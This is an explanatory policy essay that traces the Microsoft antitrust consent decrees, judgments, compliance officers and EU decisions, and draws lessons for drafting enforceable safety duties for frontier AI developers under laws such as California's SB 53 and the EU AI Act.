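# What the Microsoft antitrust cases teach about overseeing frontier AI developers

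## The Microsoft cases from 1994 to 2014

The Microsoft antitrust cases were a series of government actions in the United States and the European Union against the maker of the Windows operating system. They began with a US lawsuit in July 1994 and ended in December 2014, when Microsoft's last commitments to the European Commission, the EU's executive body and competition enforcer, expired. Four legal instruments bound the company: a US consent decree of 1995, a pair of US judgments of 2002, a Commission decision of 2004 and a set of commitments of 2009. A consent decree is a settlement of a government lawsuit that a judge enters as a binding court order. The company typically admits nothing and avoids a trial, but it can be punished for contempt of court if it breaks the terms.

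### Windows and the software that threatened it

An operating system controls a computer's hardware and runs other programs, called applications. Applications use it through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programmers call ready-made blocks of code instead of writing their own. For example, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the central appeal ruling in the American litigation, describes a Windows API that draws a box on the screen. Windows had thousands of APIs. Every operating system has its own set, so a program written for Windows will not run on a Mac until someone adapts, or "ports", it, which is slow and expensive.

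That expense protected Microsoft. Buyers wanted an operating system with many applications, and developers wrote first for the system with the most buyers, so a better product alone would not dislodge Windows. The trial judge called this loop the applications barrier to entry in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 1999 *Findings of Fact*. Microsoft had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, and Windows supported more than 70,000 applications against some 12,000 for Apple's Mac OS. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers for a rival system, OS/2 Warp, but stopped in 1996. At its peak, OS/2 Warp had about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market.

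Middleware is software, such as a browser, that runs on an operating system and has its own APIs, so developers can build other programs on it. Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and in 1995 it agreed to distribute Java, a set of programming technologies from Sun Microsystems, with the browser. Both worked on several operating systems. If developers wrote for Navigator or Java, their programs would run on any machine that had the middleware, and buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality. In 1999, no middleware product had enough APIs to support a program like a full word processor, and the trial judge expected that to take at least several more years.

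### The first settlement

The US Department of Justice first sued Microsoft in July 1994, over the contracts under which PC manufacturers licensed Windows and its predecessor, MS-DOS. The main target was the "per-processor" licence. As the government explained in the Federal Register (1994), this licence required a manufacturer to pay Microsoft a royalty for every computer it shipped with a given type of microprocessor. A manufacturer that installed a rival's system on some of those computers therefore paid for two operating systems.

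The parties settled straight away, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the decree in August 1995. Its *Final Judgment* banned per-processor licences, limited licences to one year with an option to renew for another, and stopped Microsoft from making a licence conditional on the manufacturer avoiding rival products. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported at the time that Microsoft had given the European Commission a substantially identical undertaking. Tech Monitor also pointed out that the settlement did not cover undocumented system calls, which are Windows functions that Microsoft had not described to outside programmers. Access to undisclosed interfaces later became the most troublesome part of both the 2002 judgments and the 2004 decision.

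In October 1997 the Justice Department went back to court, arguing that Microsoft had broken the decree by making manufacturers take its browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. The trial judge declined to find contempt but issued a preliminary injunction on his own initiative. In June 1998 the appeals court reversed him, holding that the bundling did not violate the decree, which allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products". The court did not decide whether the bundling broke the antitrust statute itself, but the government had already sued on that ground.

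### The 1998 suit and the breakup order

On 18 May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states filed the case that most people now mean by *United States v. Microsoft*. They accused the company of a campaign to keep Navigator, and with it Java, from becoming a platform that could compete with Windows. The charge that lasted was monopolization under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890. Section 2 requires a plaintiff to prove more than a firm's size. The firm must hold monopoly power in a defined market, and it must have wilfully acquired or kept that power by some means other than a superior product, business skill or historical accident.

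Exclusion can look much like hard competition, and the D.C. Circuit set out a sequence of steps for telling them apart. The plaintiff must first show that an act harmed the competitive process, not just one competitor. The firm may then offer a justification, for instance that the act made its product more efficient. If it does, the plaintiff must rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Courts judge the conduct by its effect and use evidence of intent only to help determine the likely effect.

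The trial took 76 days between October 1998 and June 1999. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson published his findings of fact and sent the parties to mediation, which failed after nearly four months. In April 2000 he held that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its operating-system monopoly, attempted to monopolize the browser market and illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows. On 7 June 2000 he ordered the company to split into an operating-systems business and an applications business. He adopted the plaintiffs' plan without substantive change and refused Microsoft's request to hear further evidence on it. The split never happened, because Jackson suspended the order while Microsoft appealed.

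### What the appeals court upheld

On 28 June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld much of the finding on the operating-system monopoly. It reversed the finding on the browser market, which the plaintiffs had never properly defined, and sent the tying claim back to be reconsidered under a different test. It threw out the breakup order because it had reversed part of the liability finding behind it and because Jackson had held no evidentiary hearing on the remedy. Jackson had also given secret interviews to journalists during the case and made offensive public remarks about Microsoft's officials. The appeals court found no actual bias but ordered that a different judge take over the case.

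The appeals court upheld liability only for particular acts. Several involved the two cheapest ways of getting a browser to users, which were pre-installation by PC manufacturers and bundling with internet access providers' software. Microsoft's Windows licences barred manufacturers from removing the visible means of opening Internet Explorer, altering what a customer saw on first switching on the machine, or changing the desktop in ways that could promote a rival. Microsoft also had exclusive deals with fourteen of the top fifteen access providers in North America. The court condemned these restrictions and deals, along with exclusive terms for software developers. It also condemned a deal in which Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser after Microsoft threatened to cancel the Mac version of its Office programs.

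Two features of Windows 98 also broke the law. Microsoft had taken Internet Explorer out of the utility for removing programs, and it had put browser code in the same files as operating-system code, so that deleting the browser would cripple Windows. It offered no specific justification for either. Microsoft had led Java developers to believe that its tools would produce programs for any system, when the programs ran only on Windows. Its aim, according to one internal document, was to "Kill cross-platform Java". It had also threatened to stop distributing Intel's technologies with Windows unless Intel stopped helping Sun.

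Microsoft won on other points. The court held that it could give its browser away, and even pay firms to take it. It could also stop manufacturers from automatically launching a substitute interface that hid the Windows desktop. Microsoft's version of the software that runs Java programs was lawful because it was faster on Windows, even though it was incompatible with Sun's. The court also rejected Jackson's view that Microsoft's general "course of conduct" was a separate violation. Microsoft was therefore liable only for specific acts, which later gave it room to argue about how far a remedy could reach.

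Microsoft's last defence was that nobody had shown Navigator or Java would have grown into a rival to Windows. The judges accepted that nobody could know. They held that it was enough for liability that shutting out young threats is the sort of conduct reasonably capable of helping a monopoly last, and that Navigator and Java were such threats when Microsoft acted. They called their own test for causation "rather edentulous", meaning toothless. A breakup would need a clearer causal link, and this requirement probably did as much as Jackson's interviews to move the case towards rules of conduct.

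The appeals judges were also uneasy about how long the case had taken. They ruled three years after the complaint, which was quick for so large a case. But more than six years had passed since the earliest disputed acts, and the judges remarked that such a stretch "seems like an eternity" in computing. Innovation might make a company's conduct obsolete before any court could order it to stop.

### The 2002 judgments and their extensions

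The Justice Department announced in September 2001 that it would no longer seek a breakup or pursue the tying claim. Two months later, under a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the department and nine states settled with Microsoft. The other states litigated for another year seeking stricter terms and won very little. In November 2002 Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement and entered two nearly identical final judgments, one for the parties that had settled and one for the states that had refused.

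The *Final Judgment* (2002), the settlement entered by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, forbade Microsoft to retaliate against manufacturers that shipped competing software and restricted its exclusive deals. Microsoft had to let manufacturers and users hide its middleware and replace it with another company's. It also had to disclose the APIs that its middleware used. A Technical Committee of three software experts, paid by Microsoft and reporting to the plaintiffs, monitored compliance. A compliance officer on Microsoft's staff ran the internal antitrust programme.

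Most of the later trouble came from one further duty. Section III.E, the protocol licensing duty, made Microsoft offer outsiders the communications protocols linking Windows PCs to its servers. A server is a computer that supplies data and services to many users over a network, and a communications protocol is the set of rules by which two computers exchange messages. *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (Page and Childers, 2009) argues that this duty did not address any proven violation and that its difficulties were therefore predictable. Kollar-Kotelly conceded that the duty went beyond the liability findings, but she defended it because computing was moving onto networks and an order confined to the desktop might soon be obsolete.

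The judgments were due to expire in November 2007, after five years. But Microsoft had not produced protocol documentation that satisfied the plaintiffs, and in May 2006 it agreed to extend its protocol licensing duty by two years. The court approved the extension that September. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended almost all the remaining provisions to November 2009, at the request of some of the states and against the wishes of the Justice Department. She did so, Page and Childers recount, because of the five-year delay in the documentation, though she did not find that Microsoft had violated the judgments wilfully and systematically. In April 2009 the parties agreed to extend the remaining provisions again. These expired on 12 May 2011, when the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), declared the outstanding issues resolved.

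### The European cases

In March 2004, after a five-year investigation, the European Commission found that Microsoft had broken European competition law by abusing its dominant position in two ways. It had refused to give makers of rival "work group" server systems, which handle shared files and printers in an office, the information their products needed to work properly with Windows. It had also tied Windows Media Player, its program for playing audio and video, to the operating system. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose the server interfaces and 90 days to offer a version of Windows without the player (*Commission concludes on Microsoft investigation, imposes conduct remedies and a fine*, 2004).

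The order on servers largely overlapped with the American protocol licensing duty, but it also covered the protocols that servers use among themselves. It had a stronger legal basis because the Commission had found that the refusal to share the information was itself illegal, which no American court had done.

Microsoft appealed, and on 17 September 2007 the Court of First Instance of the European Communities upheld the fine and the findings of both abuses (*The Court of First Instance Essentially Upholds the Commission's Decision*, 2007). It struck down only the arrangements for the monitoring trustee, the outside expert who checked Microsoft's compliance. The court held that the Commission could not give the trustee independent powers to investigate or make Microsoft bear the cost. A trustee had been at work since 2005. In March 2009 the European Commission replaced the full-time trustee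 with technical consultants, used as needed (*Commission adapts nature of monitoring of 2004 Microsoft Decision*, 2009).

The last European case again concerned the browser. Software developers alleged that Microsoft was abusing its position by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows, and the Commission opened a separate investigation, the German broadcaster DW reported. Microsoft settled in December 2009, agreeing to show Windows users in Europe a "choice screen" for five years, from which they could install a competing browser. The Commission made these commitments legally binding without ruling on whether Microsoft had broken the law.

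| Instrument | In force | Who monitored | Penalty behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consent decree | August 1995 to early 2002 | The Justice Department alone | Contempt of court |
| US final judgments | November 2002 to May 2011 | The Justice Department and the states, with the Technical Committee; a compliance officer inside Microsoft | Contempt of court; one extension of up to two years for wilful and systematic violations |
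| European Commission decision | From March 2004, with no fixed end | The Commission, with a monitoring trustee from 2005 to 2009 and occasional consultants afterwards | Further fines (€899 million in 2008) |
| European browser commitments | December 2009 to December 2014 | The Commission, relying largely on Microsoft's own reports | A fine of up to 10% of annual turnover (€561 million in 2013) |

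A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments that want to oversee one must rely on evidence in code and internal records that few outsiders can read, and the product changes faster than the legal proceedings. The courts faced the same problems with Microsoft. The Microsoft orders were meant to protect competition rather than prevent dangerous accidents or misuse, but they provide one of the longest records of what happens when public authorities have outside experts check a powerful software company.

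## The legal basis of an order and the wording of its duties

A government needs a legal basis to order a company to do something, and that basis limits what the order can contain. The 1995 decree rested on Microsoft's consent alone, because the company settled before any trial. The 2002 judgments came after a trial and an appeal, and they rested on the acts that the appeals court agreed were illegal. *United States v. Microsoft Corporation; Notice of Availability of Public Comments* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2002) reports that the court upheld 12 of the trial judge's 20 findings that a particular act broke the law.

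### Proof and consent

The D.C. Circuit recalled in 2004 that it had told the next judge to devise a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong". For the settlement with the Justice Department, Judge Kollar-Kotelly also had to apply the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to decide whether a government antitrust settlement is in the public interest. Congress passed the act because it distrusted deals negotiated in secret. The department received 32,392 public comments on the Microsoft settlement, and Kollar-Kotelly answered the main complaints clause by clause in her 2002 opinion.

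Judge Kollar-Kotelly applied a lenient test, under which the settlement only had to fall within the reaches of the public interest, even if she would have written a different one. Judges reviewing settlements usually have only untested allegations to consider, but this case had gone to trial, so she compared each term with the proven violations. The only change she required was that the court keep the power to act on its own initiative.

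An order can go further with a company's consent, because the company may agree to limits that no court could have imposed on it. Kollar-Kotelly relied on this more than once. The drawback is that the company bargains over the wording. In its 1998 ruling on the first decree, the D.C. Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's view that a consent decree has no purpose of its own, because the parties have opposing purposes and the text reflects as much of each as their bargaining power and skill could secure. A judge who later interprets the decree must therefore look for the bargain the parties struck, and cannot simply ask what would best protect competition.

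### The routes open against an AI developer in late 2026

Governments now place duties on frontier AI developers without first proving wrongdoing. The nearest equivalent of a Microsoft settlement is the pair of agreements that OpenAI reached with two state attorneys general in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. It wanted to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit.

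Charity law gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California authority to review OpenAI's recapitalization plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", the local outlet WGMD reported in *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the next day Jennings announced that she had issued a "statement of no objection". Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

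Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that under the Delaware terms only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the new company's directors, and the company must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the attorney general's office gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Within a year, the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, one of them the chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

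Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two states' documents. The most important, in its view, requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. This ambitious duty is hard to check, because an outsider can count directors or find out whether a notice arrived but can hardly establish what a director had in mind. The agreements are also not court orders, so the attorneys general could not simply ask a judge to hold OpenAI in contempt, as the Justice Department could with Microsoft. They had leverage only because a charity controlled the business, and they have no such leverage over a developer that was never a charity.

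A statute can impose duties on a company without a proven wrong or the company's consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A safety framework states which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too, and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

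SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that the developer itself writes and publishes. The statute lists the subjects the framework must address, including how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them. The Commission may demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in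 some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, as developers do in California, but the code prescribes more of the contents than California does.

The US federal route is the least settled. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that the result is licensing in practice, since the Commerce Department had used export controls that same month to make the developer Anthropic withdraw two models. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers may know what officials expect of them, but outsiders cannot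 tell whether a developer has complied or whether its rivals got the same terms.

The statutes look like the firmest of these options, because they apply to every large developer and anyone can read them. How much they achieve will depend on how precisely their duties are worded. The long record of Microsoft's two American orders shows what goes wrong when the wording is imprecise.

### "Integrated products"

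Much of the 1995 decree was easy to check, such as the one-year limit on licences. Confidentiality agreements with outside programmers had to end within a year of the disclosure and could not stop the programmers from writing for rival systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (1994) described some of the terms as "prophylactic in nature", because they went beyond the practices in the complaint and aimed to stop Microsoft from getting the same results by other means.

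The ban on tying, which means selling one product on condition that the buyer also takes another, was a term of this sort. The complaint had not alleged tying. The ban originated in Brussels, where the software company Novell had complained in 1993 that Microsoft was using Windows 3.11 to push MS-DOS, the Microsoft system beneath it, at the expense of Novell's competing DR-DOS. Section IV(E)(i) of the decree barred Microsoft from making an operating-system licence conditional on the manufacturer licensing any "other product". Under a proviso, the ban "shall not be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products".

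The negotiators did not define "integrated". Microsoft first claimed the right to develop integrated products "that provide technological benefits to end users", then withdrew the quoted words. It later said it had wanted to avoid vague or subjective criteria. The D.C. Circuit found this puzzling, since removing a criterion does not make a term less vague. The negotiators on the other side had accepted the deletion after Microsoft assured them that it changed nothing of substance.

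When the Justice Department went back to court over Internet Explorer in October 1997, it asked for a finding of contempt and damages of $1 million a day. To win, it had to show by clear and convincing evidence that Microsoft had broken a "clear and unambiguous" provision, and any ambiguity would count in Microsoft's favour. Microsoft cited a dictionary to argue that "integrated" meant combined or united, and that its browser and operating system were both.

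In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (1997), Judge Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered this reading plausible but probably wrong. Its plausibility was enough to defeat the contempt charge, but Jackson also thought it would make the ban "essentially meaningless". Microsoft's counsel had conceded that the company could not simply declare its word processor, Word, part of Windows, yet the dictionary definition did not clearly distinguish Word from Internet Explorer. Jackson preferred the test courts use in ordinary tying cases, which asks whether buyers want the two things separately. They plainly did, so he barred Microsoft from forcing the browser on manufacturers while the case continued.

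The appeals court reversed Jackson in June 1998, partly on procedural grounds. He had given Microsoft no notice that he was considering an injunction, and the department had offered no evidence that competition would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court then interpreted the clause by looking for two cases that the parties must have agreed on. The clause had to forbid forcing MS-DOS on buyers of Windows 3.11, which was the practice Novell complained of. It also had to permit Windows 95, which merged the functions of those two products and which the decree listed as a single product.

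The court rejected both sides' readings, because the department's would have outlawed Windows 95 and Microsoft's would have let it call MS-DOS and Windows 3.11 an integrated product just by putting their disks in one box. It instead wrote its own definition, under which a product was integrated if it combined functions in a way that offered advantages a buyer could not get by purchasing them separately and putting them together. Microsoft could not merely "bolt" two products together to hurt a rival, but it needed only a plausible claim of some advantage, and judges were to be "narrow and deferential" in examining that claim. Internet Explorer easily met the definition on the evidence so far. For instance, its code let other programs display web content without opening a separate browser and gave Windows users previews of their files.

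Judge Wald, who dissented in part, would have weighed the benefits of a combination against the evidence that the two products had separate markets. The majority replied that courts are badly equipped to judge the design of high-technology products and that such a test would be unpredictable. That worry is reasonable and will apply to any judge asked whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough. In this case, the majority's approach also gave Microsoft, the company bound by the order, the benefit of the doubt about what the order meant.

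Microsoft's lawyers wrote in a January 1998 letter that the parties had agreed to leave disputes over integrated products to a full antitrust suit, like the one the government filed that May. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor Jackson had appointed to help with the case, later called that a fair reading in a statement that quotes the letter. If that reading is right, the negotiators had postponed their main disagreement.

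### What the 2002 judgment required

The second order, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, was written with this failure in mind and is much longer and more exact. It forbade Microsoft to retaliate against a PC manufacturer by changing their commercial relations "because it is known to Microsoft" that the manufacturer was promoting rival software, selling PCs with a second operating system, or considering either. Enforcing this ban requires proof of motive, which is hard to get. But the next clause required Microsoft to license Windows to its 20 largest manufacturers on uniform terms and to post the royalties on a website that those manufacturers and the plaintiffs could read. An official who suspected retaliation could then compare what a manufacturer paid with the posted schedule.

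Microsoft also could not pay firms to support its platform software exclusively or in a fixed percentage, unless the firm represented that it could practicably give rival software equal or greater support and Microsoft accepted this in good faith. Critics said this exception invited Microsoft to collect worthless assurances. The Justice Department answered that Microsoft would not be acting in good faith if it pressured a firm for the assurance or put it into every contract as boilerplate. Another exception covered deals in which Microsoft licensed technology from someone else. Kollar-Kotelly said she would probably not have drawn it so broadly, but she approved it because the department had given a legitimate reason.

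The judgment required Microsoft only to let manufacturers and users hide the browser and put another in its place. It did not require Microsoft to remove browser code from Windows, although the appeals court had held that mixing browser and Windows code broke the law. Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the harm came from the browser's visible presence, which discouraged manufacturers from adding a second one, and that removing code could break other companies' programs. The judgment also barred Windows from prompting users for permission to rearrange a manufacturer's icons until 14 days after they first switched on the PC. The 14-day period was a compromise that critics thought too short, but its meaning was clear.

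The disclosure duties had similar triggers. Microsoft had to disclose the interfaces used by a new major version of its middleware no later than the last major test release, which the government expected two to seven months before the product went on sale. For a new version of Windows, the duty began when Microsoft offered a test version to subscribers of its developer network or distributed 150,000 test copies. Outside developers wanted the information sooner, but the government answered that interfaces keep changing until late in development and that early documents could mislead people who relied on them.

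The word "interoperate" was as loose as "integrated" had been. Two of the disclosure duties depended on it, but the judgment did not define it. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had given the word a different meaning in its submissions in Europe. When Kollar-Kotelly asked about this, Microsoft's lawyer assured her that the two sides had "a meeting of the minds", and she accepted that. The parties' only fix was to add "or communicate" after "interoperate" in the protocol licensing duty. They left the other disclosure clause unchanged.

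A security exception let Microsoft withhold parts of its interfaces and protocols where disclosure would compromise the security of a particular installation of anti-virus, encryption, anti-piracy or similar systems. It could also require licensees of these technologies to have a reasonable business need and no history of software piracy. Many commenters expected Microsoft to label anything it liked a security matter, but Kollar-Kotelly read the exception narrowly. It applied only if disclosure would actually compromise security, not if the risk was hypothetical, and "particular installation" meant specific users' systems, not every copy of a product. An AI developer will need a similar exception, because the details of a dangerous-capability test can help someone misuse a model, and the judge's narrow reading is worth copying too.

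Many of the duties applied to a "Windows Operating System Product", and the last sentence of that term's definition let Microsoft decide "in its sole discretion" which software code made up such a product. This continued the deference to product design that the appeals court had shown in 1998. It also let Microsoft influence how far its own duties extended. The protocol licensing duty, for example, covered only protocols built into a Windows Operating System Product.

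The drafters reduced this problem by naming existing middleware, such as Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player, and by covering future browsers, email programs, media players and instant messaging programs. For any other new kind of program, coverage depended partly on whether Microsoft had distributed it separately from Windows and given it a trademarked name. A name made up of "Windows" and a generic word did not count. Microsoft's packaging and branding decisions could therefore determine whether the judgment applied to a kind of middleware that nobody had thought of in 2002.

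The Justice Department agreed to a judgment lasting five years, although staff were not supposed to negotiate decrees shorter than ten years under its own manual. It accepted the shorter term because the industry moved fast and the department worried that a longer decree would turn into regulation.

### The dispute over the protocol licensing duty

The protocol licensing duty, Section III.E, was not based on a proven violation. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, trace the duty to a common belief in the industry that Microsoft manipulated its interfaces to disable rivals' programs. Netscape had made this charge in a 1996 paper that helped prompt the government's case, but the government left the charge out of its complaint. It came up again only in settlement talks after the liability trial, so neither side ever had to prove or disprove it.

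Page and Childers object on principle, because they think an antitrust remedy should remove the obstacles to competition that a violation created and then let competition work. Courts are suited well enough to ordering a firm to stop doing something, but an order to supply something continuously, on fair terms, requires a judge to act as a regulator, and federal judges are generalists with other cases to hear. In their later article, Page and Childers add that American firms are normally free to refuse to deal with a rival. Courts override that freedom only in narrow circumstances, for instance where rivals cannot compete without a resource and have no practical alternative to it. Nobody had shown that any developer needed these protocols. The duty was meant to help unknown firms with unknown technologies at some future time, and Page and Childers think this should have warned everyone of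 the problems to come.

Kollar-Kotelly conceded the gap, but answered that a court may go beyond the exact acts a company committed if the order stays close to the theory of the case. In this case, the theory was that Microsoft had suppressed software that might grow into a rival platform, and the next such platform might appear on servers. Microsoft could build features into Windows that only its own servers could use and keep the details to itself. The appeals court upheld the duty in 2004, but noted how hard it was to write a forward-looking rule about conduct that nobody had found illegal. By 2008 Kollar-Kotelly was calling the duty "the cornerstone" of the remedies.

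Page and Childers were right that the duty would be hard to carry out, but it is less clear that this was because no violation had been proven. The European Commission imposed a similar duty in 2004 after finding that Microsoft had broken the law, and it still had to fine Microsoft again before it got what it wanted. In both places Microsoft had to explain a large and changing body of software to outsiders it had not been written for, which would have been hard whatever the legal basis. A proven violation would have helped in a more practical way, by identifying firms that Microsoft had shut out and the information they lacked. The court could then have asked those firms whether they now had that information.

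The objection of principle has little force against AI safety laws, which have to look forward because their purpose is to prevent disasters that have not happened. Page and Childers were criticizing judges who take on a regulator's work in an antitrust case, and they quote with approval Dennis Carlton and Randal Picker, who think duties to share are generally better imposed through well-designed regulation. A legislature that requires safety testing is doing its ordinary job. The practical warning still applies, though. If a law makes a developer publish test results or risk assessments, some identifiable person should need them and be able to judge their quality.

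### Redrafting a safety commitment

Safety frameworks are more exposed to these problems than the Microsoft judgments were. Microsoft had to bargain over every clause with the Justice Department, whereas under SB 53 the developer drafts alone. It can also rewrite its framework later, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose that a framework contains this invented but typical sentence:

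> We will apply appropriate safeguards before deploying any model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks.

Almost every word would give a lawyer something to work with. "Appropriate" and "significantly" have no measure. "Deploying" may or may not include use by the company's own staff, and "model" may or may not include an old model with new tools. If a regulator had to show a clear breach of a clear promise, as the Justice Department did in 1997, any plausible reading would protect the developer. A checkable version might run as follows, with numbers that are only illustrations:

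> Before anyone outside the evaluation team, including other employees, uses a new model, we will run the cyberattack tests in Annex A with the tools and computing budget stated there. If the model completes 20% or more of the tests, we will not release it, inside or outside the company, until the safeguards in Annex B are running and an outside tester has spent 200 hours trying and failing to defeat them. We will send the regulator all results within seven days. "New model" includes an existing model that we have trained further or given new tools. We will change an annex only after giving the regulator 30 days' notice and our reasons.

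An inspector could check each of these sentences against a record. The threshold serves the same purpose as the 150,000 test copies in the Microsoft judgment, and the definition of "new model" denies the developer the kind of discretion that Microsoft kept over the contents of Windows. A security exception could let the developer withhold Annex A from the public, but never from the regulator. Two worked examples would also help, one of a model that the clause covers and one of a model that it does not. The appeals court had to reconstruct such a pair from the negotiating history before it could interpret "integrated products".

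Legislators probably know too little to pick the 20% well themselves, but they could require each developer to state a number and name a test in its framework. A developer might then choose a threshold that no model would ever reach, but it would have to do so in public, where rivals and researchers could object.

Companies can evade precise rules. A company can train a model to score just under the line, or find a dangerous use that Annex A does not test for. When critics complained in 2002 that one of the Justice Department's clauses on deals with software developers was too general, the department argued that exact rules are easier to get round and that established legal terms let a court look at the substance of a deal. In the 1998 ruling, the appeals court held that a judge who cannot find contempt may still clarify what an order means from then on. A framework could therefore combine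 exact rules with a general promise not to defeat the purpose of the tests. A regulator would use the general promise to get the rules clarified, and only breaches of the exact rules would carry penalties.

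## Compliance duties inside the company

A court order binds a corporation, but the salespeople, lawyers and engineers who might break it may never read it. The 2002 judgments therefore specified how Microsoft had to inform its leaders, collect their signatures and handle complaints. These duties cost little, and a legislature could easily copy them into an AI safety law. But Microsoft reported carrying them out every year while its protocol documentation, which the judge came to treat as central, had serious problems.

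### The compliance officer and the annual signature

The settlement text that the U.S. Department of Justice submitted in November 2002 gave Microsoft 30 days to name an employee as compliance officer. Within the same 30 days, the compliance officer had to send the judgment to every director and corporate officer. Anyone who later took one of those posts had to receive a copy promptly.

Once a year the compliance officer had to brief the same people on the judgment and on antitrust law, and remind them that the company's lawyers would answer questions. Each of them then signed a certificate stating that they had read the judgment, agreed to abide by it, and understood that failing to comply could lead to a finding of contempt of court. The compliance officer kept a record of who had received the judgment and who had signed the certificate.

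The judgment already applied to Microsoft's officers, directors and employees, so the signature created no new duty. But an executive who had signed would find it hard to claim in court that nobody had told them about contempt.

Outsiders could complain to the plaintiffs, the Technical Committee or the compliance officer, who had to run a website for receiving complaints. Microsoft then had 30 days to resolve or reject the complaint. It had to tell the Technical Committee about the complaint and its outcome, and keep a record of every complaint and its response. The Technical Committee could keep a complainant's name secret, which mattered to firms that depended on Microsoft for Windows. The judgment provided this channel only for outsiders, and although it barred Microsoft from retaliating against PC manufacturers and other companies, it did not extend that protection to employees who reported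 violations.

### The committee of outside directors

The states that refused to settle won a stronger compliance officer role. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2002), Judge Kollar-Kotelly adopted their proposal that the officer be a senior employee with significant autonomy from the company. She agreed with Microsoft that only officers and directors should have to sign the compliance certificates.

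The states' judgment also required the board to create, within 30 days, a compliance committee of at least three directors who were not present or former Microsoft employees. That excluded Bill Gates, the chairman, and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive. The board created the committee a week after the ruling (Bekker 2002, *Microsoft Board Creates Antitrust Compliance Committee*). It chose James Cash of Harvard Business School to chair the committee, with Raymond Gilmartin, who ran the drug company Merck, and Ann McLaughlin Korologos, a former US labor secretary, as members. The board's resolution required the committee to keep minutes and report its actions to the full board (Microsoft 2002).

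| | Settlement with the Justice Department | Judgment for the non-settling states |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the compliance officer | Microsoft | The committee of outside directors |
| Whom the officer reported to | Not specified | The committee and the chief executive |
| Who could remove the officer | Not specified | The chief executive, with the committee's agreement |
| First holder | David Dadoun | Odell Guyton |

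Carlson (2002), in *Ruling Not a Shock to IT Users*, wrote that the judge would hold Microsoft's directors responsible for carrying out the settlement. The compliance officer reported to the chief executive and a committee of Microsoft's own board, so a technology executive quoted in the article was too hopeful in believing that the officer would also answer to the court. In March 2003 the committee appointed Guyton, a former federal prosecutor who had been Microsoft's director of compliance since December 2001 and who kept that job. The judgment mainly gave him job security, because management could no longer dismiss him without the consent of three outsiders.

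### What Microsoft said it did

Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from status reports the parties filed with the court. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2003), the plaintiffs wrote the sections on enforcement and Microsoft wrote the section on its own compliance, so the figures in the next two paragraphs are the company's. The plaintiffs had some chance to question them, because Microsoft presented its training and complaint systems at two-day reviews on its campus.

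Microsoft reported that by June 2003 every officer and director had completed the first annual training. The company went well beyond the order by also training other employees. Since November 2001 it had held more than 275 sessions for them, training over 12,500 people in more than sixty countries, though some attended more than once. Staff who sold Windows to PC manufacturers had to attend sessions on the ban on retaliation. The certificates also went further than the Justice Department's text, since signers declared that, to their knowledge, they had not violated the judgments.

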